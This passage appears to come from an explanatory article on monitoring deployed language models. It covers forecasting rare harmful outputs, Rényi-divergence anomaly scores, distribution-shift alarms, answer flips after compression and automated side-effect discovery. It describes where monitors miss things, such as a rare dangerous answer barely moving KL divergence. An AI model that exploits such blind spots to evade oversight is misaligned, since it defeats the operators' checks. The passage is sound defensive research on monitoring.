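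All of these methods have to produce the rare output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead predict how likely the worst prompt will be to produce a behaviour in a deployment much larger than the test. For each test prompt, they measure the probability that a reply shows the behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, but the largest tend to grow in a regular way with the number of prompts.

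Let q(n) be the output probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues find that, for large n, −ln q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose q(100) is e⁻²⁰, or 2 in a billion, and q(1,000) is e⁻¹⁰, or 45 in a million. Multiplying n by ten halved the exponent, so the forecast for q(10,000) is e⁻⁵, or 0.7%, and for q(100,000) it is e⁻²·⁵, or 8%. The researchers fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

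They tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so if that average and the 72% cover the same forecasts, the remaining forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the prompts.

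Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which can be computed exactly from the model's token probabilities. But a harmful reply can take many forms, and estimating their total probability by repeated sampling takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues suggest that their importance sampling estimates could replace the fixed sentence's probability.

A deployment can also be risky even if each prompt carries little risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this overall chance by combining measured and extrapolated probabilities.

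The forecasts assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. Jones and colleagues didn't test the forecasts when the two distributions differ, and they note that attackers may change their requests in response to the model's answers.

### Events that nobody named

Each method requires the operator to choose the event, the judge and the prompts in advance. A choice that is too narrow can be hard to correct later. After collecting samples, Liu and colleagues tested this by lowering the toxicity score at which a story counted as an event. Plain sampling gave the wider event a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, but the samples from Angell and colleagues' method gave only 1.2 × 10⁻⁴. The proposal had concentrated on the original event, so it rarely produced the milder stories that now counted too.

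Estimates from three of the four versions of Weighted Ensemble were within about 2% of the plain-sampling figure, and the fourth was 14% too high. Because Weighted Ensemble's replies come from the original model, an operator can reuse them to estimate the probability of a new event, as with plain samples, but only once someone has thought of that event. For example, when a bug put stray Thai words into Claude's replies in 2025, an estimate of how often Claude gave dangerous answers could have stayed unchanged.

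## Can a divergence flag a single unusual output?

An operator might want to catch something like a stray Thai word the first time it appears, without specifying it in advance. This requires flagging a single output as an anomaly, whereas drift shows only across many outputs. If the reference assistant promises a refund in 1% of its replies, one such promise is unusual but isn't evidence of drift. If technical questions replace billing questions, the distribution of replies changes even though each reply looks ordinary.

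Comparing one output directly with the reference gives very little information. Suppose P always returns the observed output x. Then

D_α(P‖Q) = −ln Q(x)

at every order. This is just the surprisal of x, so the choice of order makes no difference.

A language model computes a full next-token distribution for every token of a reply. An operator with access to these distributions can compare each one with a fixed distribution or with distributions recorded on normal data.

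### Comparing next-token distributions with a uniform one

The simplest comparison is with the uniform distribution u over the V tokens in the vocabulary. For a next-token distribution p,

D_α(p‖u) = ln V − H_α(p)

where H_α(p) = 1/(1 − α) · ln Σ p(x)^α is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how widely p spreads its probability. The divergence is ln V when the model is certain of the next token and 0 when all tokens are equally likely.

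When the reference distribution is uniform, as it is when ecologists use the measure, low orders emphasise the unlikely tokens. Suppose two distributions share a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. The first gives one token a probability of 90% and divides the other 10% evenly among the remaining 9,999. The second gives two tokens 50% each and the rest almost nothing.

| Order | One token at 90%, thin tail | Two tokens at 50% |
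|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.24 nats | 8.52 nats |
| 1 | 7.96 nats | 8.52 nats |
| 2 | 9.00 nats | 8.52 nats |

The first distribution is much closer to uniform at order 1/2, but the second is slightly closer at order 2. The thin tail supplies 97% of the sum in the entropy formula at order 1/2, but only about a millionth of it at order 2.

Order 2 better reflects how hard it is to predict the next token. Guessing the most likely token would be wrong 10% of the time for the first distribution and 50% for the second. Order 1/2 mainly reflects how much of the vocabulary has some probability.

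### RAINPROOF

*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) used such divergences to detect inputs unlike a model's training data, such as Catalan text given to a Spanish-to-English translation model. One such model returned "Bon any nou!" (Catalan for "Happy New Year!") unchanged.

Their first score needs no examples of normal data. It averages D_α(p‖u) over all the tokens in the output. The second score uses a set of normal inputs:

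1. Run the model on each normal input and average the next-token distributions over the output, which leaves one distribution per input.
2. Do the same for the new input, which gives a distribution p̄.
3. Compute D_α(r‖p̄) for every recorded distribution r, and take the smallest value as the score.

For the first score, Darrin and colleagues recommend order 1/2 and a temperature of 2. The *lm_polygraph.estimators.renyi_neg* module in LM-Polygraph, a software library for measuring uncertainty, uses the same values by default. Together, they give the tail much more weight. The temperature alone reduces the leading token's probability in the first example from 90% to 2.9%. In the sum at order 1/2, each token then counts in proportion to the fourth root of its original probability, so a token with a probability of one in 100 million counts a hundredth as much as one with a probability of 1.

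The second score worked best at orders close to 0, but this is not a reason to prefer low orders in general, because the formula puts the recorded distribution first. By the rule for swapping arguments, D_0.1(r‖p̄) ranks inputs exactly as D_0.9(p̄‖r) does. Near order 0, the score therefore ranks inputs almost as the KL divergence of the new distribution from the recorded one would.

The tests covered three kinds of change. Translation models received text in a different language, or medical and parliamentary texts instead of everyday sentences. A chatbot trained for task-oriented conversations received other kinds of dialogue, such as meetings and telephone calls. The table gives the average AUC.

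| Score | Needs normal examples | Language | Subject | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rényi divergence from uniform | No | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rényi divergence from recorded distributions | Yes | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Distance between embeddings (Mahalanobis) | Yes | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Probability of the most likely token | No | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Likelihood of the output | No | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |

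Both Rényi scores beat likelihood on every kind of change, but an AUC of 0.95 can still mean many false alarms. At the threshold where the first score caught 95% of inputs in another language, it also flagged 25% of normal inputs. If 1% of a translation service's inputs were in the wrong language, only about 4% of alarms at that threshold would be correct.

The advantage was also smaller or absent on some larger models. On BLOOMZ, a multilingual model not specifically trained on German, the first score detected German with an AUC of only 0.58, and the second with 0.71. When the researchers tried to detect sentences whose language didn't match the language label on the translation model NLLB, likelihood had an AUC of 0.80 and the first Rényi score 0.57. Darrin and colleagues suggest that these inputs weren't really unfamiliar to NLLB, since it handles so many languages.

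The paper is unclear about what a high value of the first score means. The formula gives a high value when the model is confident, but the paper treats high values as a sign of an unfamiliar input and also describes them as uncertainty. A model may be very confident when it simply copies an unfamiliar Catalan sentence, but other unfamiliar inputs may flatten its distributions and lower the score. An operator should check on known examples whether unfamiliar inputs raise or lower the score.

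### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Because a model can handle an unfamiliar input well or a familiar one badly, Darrin and colleagues also measured how discarding flagged inputs affected translation quality. They set the thresholds to remove about 20% of normal inputs. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose from 48.1 to 54.8 with the first Rényi score and to 55.3 with likelihood. Likelihood also discarded fewer inputs, although the Rényi score removed more of the unfamiliar ones (up to 62%, compared with 45%).

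They also report that higher likelihood went with better translations for familiar inputs but worse ones for unfamiliar inputs. This reversal appeared with only one of their three quality measures, where the correlation went from 0.25 to −0.23. With the other two, it fell from 0.28 to 0.06 and from 0.44 to 0.23. Likelihood is therefore a less reliable sign of quality on unfamiliar inputs, but the evidence that higher likelihood predicts worse translations there is weak.

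*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2024) tested the first Rényi score as a detector of poor answers, using two language models on question answering, translation and summarisation. It evaluated the score by the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how much average quality improves as one discards the outputs with the highest uncertainty scores. The ratio is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

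| Output length in characters | Rényi divergence from uniform | Mean token entropy | Probability of the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| 7–24 | −0.54 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 86–138 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| 211–1,000 | −0.15 | 0.17 | 0.26 |

The Rényi score was often no better than random, and for outputs of 7 to 24 characters it was much worse than random. Treating confidence as uncertainty could explain that negative result, since entropy did well on the same outputs, but it can't easily explain the positive value for longer outputs. The heavy weight on the tail may also matter, because a tail that helps to identify Catalan may not help much in judging whether an answer is correct.

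Newer studies give little reason to prefer the score for this purpose. *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) tried Rényi divergence and a related measure, Fisher–Rao distance, in a fairness test of eight language models. Pythia-1B ranked first by one measure and sixth by the other. The study recommends perplexity, which is based on the average surprisal per token, because it is easier to interpret. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) includes RAINPROOF in its survey but not among the 16 methods it tests on direct answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) compares 16 uncertainty scores, none of which is a Rényi score. Its results are still relevant to Rényi scores because entropy and likelihood use the same token probabilities.

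### Correct but improbable, wrong but probable

An output can be improbable because there are many good alternatives. If someone asks for a desert animal and the model divides its probability evenly among 50 correct answers, each has a probability of 2%. Different wordings of the same answer also divide the probability.

Goloburda and colleagues measured this effect with 539 sets of related questions. One version of each question had a single correct answer, and another accepted any one of several. With several correct answers, the prediction rejection ratio fell from 0.593 to 0.405 for mean token entropy and from 0.580 to 0.417 for the output's probability. All 16 scores got worse, and a method that asks the model how confident it is fell the most, from 0.611 to 0.262.

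Divergence from uniform can fail to distinguish a confident error from a confident correct answer. If one model gives "Canberra" a probability of 99% as the capital of Australia, and another gives "Sydney" 99%, their distributions can have the same divergence from uniform at every order. The formula depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which token has which probability.

In an extreme case reported by Ou and colleagues, mean token entropy had an AUC of 0.38 for telling right answers from wrong ones, so the wrong answers tended to have lower entropy. They tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems without letting it reason first. Almost all its answers were wrong, so the AUC depends on very few correct ones. On trivia questions, the AUC was 0.69.

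Sampling several replies to the same prompt and checking whether their meanings agree often works better. These methods performed best in both Vashurin's and Ou's comparisons. But they can't detect an error that the model repeats every time, and one of the best had an AUC of 0.46 on the mathematics problems.

### A detector for text written by AI

In *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use Rényi entropy to score single texts. Their detector is meant to distinguish human-written text from text written by a language model, not to identify text that is wrong, dangerous or unusual for a particular model.

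The detector runs the text through a language model and finds the positions where the actual token had the lowest probability, typically the lowest 7% to 13%. Over these positions, it separately averages the log-probability of the actual token and the Rényi entropy of the full next-token distribution. The score is a weighted sum of the two averages.

The method focuses on unlikely tokens because common phrases are similar in human and AI writing. In one comparison on news texts, the least likely tokens in AI text were on average 9.7 times as probable as those in human text, while the ratio for the other tokens was 1.4. Very improbable tokens are therefore a sign of human authorship here. The detector flags text that is too predictable, so an operator who treated its alarms as signs of anomalies would be misreading them.

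A version with an extra normalising step averaged an AUC of 0.932 across texts from 12 models, compared with 0.915 for the best earlier method. Most of the performance came from the log-probabilities. On Reddit posts, removing the entropy lowered the AUC only from 0.956 to 0.947, while removing the log-probabilities lowered it to 0.638. Changing the order of the entropy made a difference of less than one percentage point. The results therefore support the focus on unlikely tokens much more strongly than the use of Rényi entropy.

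### Why length matters

The surprisal of a whole output is the sum of its tokens' surprisals, so it grows with length. If each token has a probability of one half, a 50-token reply has a surprisal of 35 nats and a 500-token reply has 347. An alarm set at 100 nats would then flag every reply longer than 144 tokens.

Dividing by the number of tokens removes this trend but, as with API-TAIL's scores, the other tokens in a long reply can then mask a single strange one. Using only the least likely token avoids this problem but makes long replies look suspicious again. If one token in 1,000 normally falls below some probability limit, 5% of 50-token replies contain such a token, compared with 39% of 500-token replies. For other scores, Darrin and colleagues tried replacing the average with the minimum and maximum and found no useful improvement.

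The operator can instead compare each reply with normal replies of similar length. Guo and colleagues use the model itself to set the expected level. In their normalised version, they draw 100 alternative tokens at each position and, for each set of draws, average the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens. They then subtract the mean of these averages from the text's own average and divide the result by the standard deviation of the averages from the draws.

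Normalising makes scores comparable but doesn't locate an error. Perplexity adjusts for length, yet in the benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues, its prediction rejection ratio fell from 0.71 for the shortest outputs to 0.26 for the longest. For biographies, they also scored each factual claim separately, so that averaging over a long text wouldn't hide one doubtful date.

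## Does a detected shift mean that the model has become worse?

A divergence depends only on how probable the outputs are, not on what they mean. Suppose a medical assistant used to open half its replies with "Hello" and half with "Hi", and now always opens with "Hi". The KL divergence is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and no patient is worse off. Now suppose that one question in 100,000 is about a particular drug. The assistant used to answer it with a dangerous dose once in a million times, and now does so every time. For questions and replies taken together, the KL divergence is

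0.00001 × ln 1,000,000 = 0.00014 nats

or about one five-thousandth of the value for the greeting.

At order 2, the divergence is still 0.69 nats for the greeting, while for the dangerous dose it is ln 11, or about 2.4 nats. But a harmless new phrase, such as the new product name in the earlier example, can raise a high-order divergence just as much.

### The same shift with different effects

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift benign if the model performs about as well as before, and harmful if it performs substantially worse. One of their examples is a classifier that sorts points into two classes, each of which forms a normally distributed cluster. Suppose the share of class 1 rises from 25% to 75%, as the share of gift returns might before a holiday, while the points within each class look the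 same as before. The KL divergence is 0.55 nats however far apart the clusters are, but the effect on the error rate depends on how much they overlap:

| Distance between cluster centres (standard deviations) | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 12.7% | 26.0% |

A shift can even make the model more accurate. If the share of class 1 falls from 25% to 10% in the second case, the error rate drops to 8.7%.

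### Alarms that follow the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test whether the error rate has risen by more than a tolerance the operator chooses:

1. Measure the error rate on reference data with known correct answers, and calculate an upper confidence limit for it.
2. As correct answers for the deployed data arrive, keep updating a lower confidence limit for the current error rate.
3. Raise an alarm if the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

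The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every answer. If each limit has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the false-alarm rate is at most 5%. This caution makes the alarm less sensitive. In one simulation with 1,000 reference examples, the upper limit was about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the current error rate had to be clearly more than 7.5 points above that measured rate to cause an alarm.

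In an experiment on handwritten digits, researchers trained a network on clean images and then tested it on digits that were blurred, crossed by a zigzag line, or moved to a different position. Only the moved digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although they look the least damaged to a person. In another experiment, they added three levels of fog to photographs, and only the thickest fog consistently did enough harm to cause an alarm.

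If the data keep changing, the test tracks the average error rate since monitoring began, so a long period with few errors can hide a later rise. Suppose the error rate is 5% for the first 10,000 answers and 25% after that. With a tolerance of 5 points, the average takes another 3,333 answers to pass 10%, even without sampling error.

Starting a new test at every answer avoids this delay but makes false alarms more frequent. If each test has a false-alarm rate of 5%, the theory guarantees an average of only 20 answers before a false alarm. To guarantee an average of 100,000, each test needs a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) presents another method, which on average detects larger rises in error sooner.

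Like KL divergence, an average error rate can barely change when a rare harm becomes much more common. If a dangerous answer goes from one in a million replies to one in a thousand, the error rate rises by only about 0.1 percentage points. An operator could track that answer separately with a much smaller tolerance, but would have to specify it in advance and measure its rate directly.

### When correct answers are scarce

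Tests of this kind need correct answers, which may be expensive or slow to arrive. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) aims to detect a harmful rise in error quickly while still controlling false alarms. In prediction-powered methods, a second model predicts the missing answers, and a small set of true answers is used to correct its bias. For example, suppose the second model labels 8% of 10,000 replies as wrong. In a sample that people have also checked, the model labels 7% as wrong and people label 9% as wrong. Adding the difference of 2 percentage points to the original 8% gives a corrected estimate of 10%.

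In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) instead recreate the shift in older data with known answers and measure the model's performance there. This requires knowing what caused the shift. For example, a credit model may still predict well if recorded incomes fall because a bank's customers have become poorer, but if they fall because of a currency conversion error, the model is working from false data. On real datasets with simulated faults, separating real changes from data errors generally improved the estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

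Other methods don't need correct answers for the deployed data. *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan, 2022) introduced one called Detectron. It trains new classifiers to agree with the original model on the training data but disagree with it as often as possible on the deployed inputs. Agreement takes priority, so disagreeing on all the deployed inputs counts for less than getting one more training example right. If the deployed inputs resemble the training data, the new classifiers can't disagree on many of them without also disagreeing on training examples. Detectron compares their disagreement rate with that of classifiers trained to disagree on unseen reference inputs, and reports a harmful shift if the rate on the deployed inputs is much higher.

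Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron detected shifts better than earlier methods, especially when given as few as ten deployed inputs. But a high disagreement rate shows only that the training data don't determine the right answers for the new inputs, so the original model's answers may still be correct.

Later work has found problems with this approach. According to *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, disagreement indicates worse performance only under certain assumptions about the shift, and training the extra classifiers can require fine-tuning a large network. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) identifies a flaw in the training objective and proposes a replacement that matters only when there are more than two classes.

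No method can detect every decline without correct answers, as the earlier example of a new strain of illness shows.

### Answers that flip when a model is compressed

Companies often compress language models to make them cheaper to run, for example through quantization, which stores their weights with fewer bits. They usually check the result by comparing accuracy before and after. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) showed that this check can miss many changed answers. If 60 of 1,000 answers change from right to wrong and 60 change from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 12% of the answers have "flipped". Across six quantization methods and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by 2% at most, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

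The two kinds of flip nearly cancel because models tend to have lower confidence in their wrong answers. When Dutta and colleagues compressed the largest Llama 2 model to 4 bits, 5.0% of its correct answers on the MMLU knowledge test changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones. When a wrong answer to a four-option question changes, one of the three alternatives is correct.

It is less clear how much these flips matter to users. In 80 short conversations scored by GPT-4, compression to 4 bits lowered the largest Llama 2 model's score from 7.43 to 7.02 out of 10, but raised the 13-billion-parameter version's from 6.52 to 6.81. The researchers attribute smaller models' gains to noise in the scoring, but noise could also explain part of the losses. They describe flips as only a warning that behaviour has changed.

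KL divergence tracked the flips closely, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU. But Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, studied 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models and found that this relationship doesn't carry over well from one model or kind of text to another. Felicio counts a flip whenever the most likely next token changes, whether or not either token is correct. The flip rate was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05 and 95% of ratios between 0.89 and 1.29.

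For small changes, the flip rate grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, so it depends on how the divergence is spread over the text. If each of 100 tokens has a KL divergence of 0.0025 nats, the average is 0.0025 and the average square root is 0.05. If one token has 0.25 nats and the others have none, the average is still 0.0025, but the average square root is only 0.005. The first case can therefore have about ten times as many flips as the second, even though the reported KL divergence is the same.

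Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10% and counted how often the copy with more flips had the lower divergence. For copies of the same model on the same set of texts, this happened in 0.2% of pairs with KL divergence. Across different models and texts, it happened in 10.8% of pairs with KL divergence and 1.3% with total variation.

Even an accurate count of flips doesn't show whether they make the model better or worse. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from the model Gemma-3-4B. Both gave a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and nearly the same flip rate on school mathematics problems, but one lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points and the other raised it by 4.8.

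Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express this as a formula. Let v be the number of questions that only one of the two models answers correctly, f the share of these that the compressed model gets right, and N the total number of questions. Then

new score = old score + v(2f − 1)/N

With 1,000 questions and v = 100, the score falls by 4 points if f is 0.3 and rises by 2 points if f is 0.6. The researchers tested 28 compressed versions of one model and 41 of another, and calculated these rank correlations:

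| Correlation of KL divergence with | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Devstral-Small-2-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Score, all versions | −0.72 | −0.86 |
| Score, versions close to the original | 0.00 | −0.24 |
| v, versions close to the original | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| f, versions close to the original | −0.14 | −0.41 |

KL divergence was good at identifying badly damaged models, but of little use for choosing among the better ones. The second finding is partly circular, because the researchers set the limit for "close to the original" so that the correlation with the score would not be statistically significant. When they instead selected versions that kept at least 99% of the original score, the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23, but differences between such similar scores may be mostly noise.

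Both studies compute KL(Q‖P), with the reference Q first, which is less sensitive to new behaviour than the reverse direction. A compressed model could therefore have a low reported KL divergence and still have acquired a rare harmful behaviour.

### Finding out what changed

After an alarm, the operator can break the divergence down by category. In the support assistant's KL divergence, handovers to a human and unauthorised refund promises contribute almost equally, but they may differ greatly in cost. If a handover costs $5 and an unauthorised promise costs $50, the average cost per reply has risen by

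0.06 × $5 + 0.04 × $50 = $2.30

and refund promises account for 87% of the increase.

In this breakdown, a positive contribution means that a category has become more common. Ba applies the same rule when the reference is also a sample, but the rule fails in that case. The standard test statistic then compares both samples with their combined frequencies, so no category can have a negative contribution. In Ba's chatbot example, billing questions fell from 18% to 15% of requests and still made a positive contribution. To see whether a category has become more or less common, the operator should compare the two percentages directly.

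Identifying which categories drifted also takes more data than detecting the drift. In Ba's simulation, two of five categories drifted. The method identified exactly those two in 61% of runs with 500 outputs in each sample, 83% with 1,000 and 98% with 5,000.

A breakdown can show only changes in categories the operator has already defined. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, use language models to suggest differences in plain language:

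1. Group prompts by topic, and have both models answer the same prompts.
2. Show a language model about 20 pairs of answers from one group, and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give another language model this description and new answers from the same group, without revealing which model wrote them, and have it score how well each answer fits the description of either model.
4. Keep the description if the scores separate the two models better than chance would, using the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit false discoveries.

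To test the method, the researchers gave one copy of a model a hidden instruction to adopt a personality, such as a particular set of values. They did four runs for each of 36 personalities. In every run, the method identified the personality from at least one group of prompts about something else, and on average it did so from 65% of those groups.

The researchers also examined a Llama 3 model whose weights had been edited to change ten facts. The edited model often drifted into politics involving Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union, probably because some of the edits concerned those places. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change. In a model trained to forget Harry Potter, the method found no differences on personality prompts but more incomplete and incorrect answers on prompts about people and other named subjects.

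Proposing and testing a description costs about $0.09 on average. A description that passes helps tell the models apart, but some of its details may be false. The method can also miss rare failures, as Pope and colleagues acknowledge.

### Harms nobody has listed

Supporters of general divergences can reply that a test for known harms finds only what someone thought to look for. Few people would have written a test for unwanted references to Albania, or for Thai words in Claude's English replies. A comparison of whole distributions can detect such changes without anyone having to list them in advance, although it may need a lot of data if they are rare.

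A general comparison can also give an earlier warning. A bank may wait years to learn whether new borrowers repay their loans, but it can compare this week's applicants with earlier ones immediately. But someone has to investigate every alarm, and if most turn out to be harmless, staff may stop taking them seriously.

The case for general divergences is strongest when the model is not supposed to change. If a provider promises to keep serving the same model, any real difference breaks that promise, whether or not the answers get worse. Any real difference is also a failure when a compressed model has to reproduce the original's answers exactly. For this purpose, Felicio recommends counting the flips if both models are available, and using total variation to compare published results.

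For a spam filter or a sales forecast, tracking the error rate makes more sense than tracking a divergence, because the inputs change constantly and the correct answers arrive soon. When the answers arrive late, as in lending, a divergence is more useful for deciding what to check than for deciding whether to withdraw the model. For example, if the share of self-employed applicants has doubled, the bank can have experts review a sample of the model's decisions on them instead of waiting for the first defaults.
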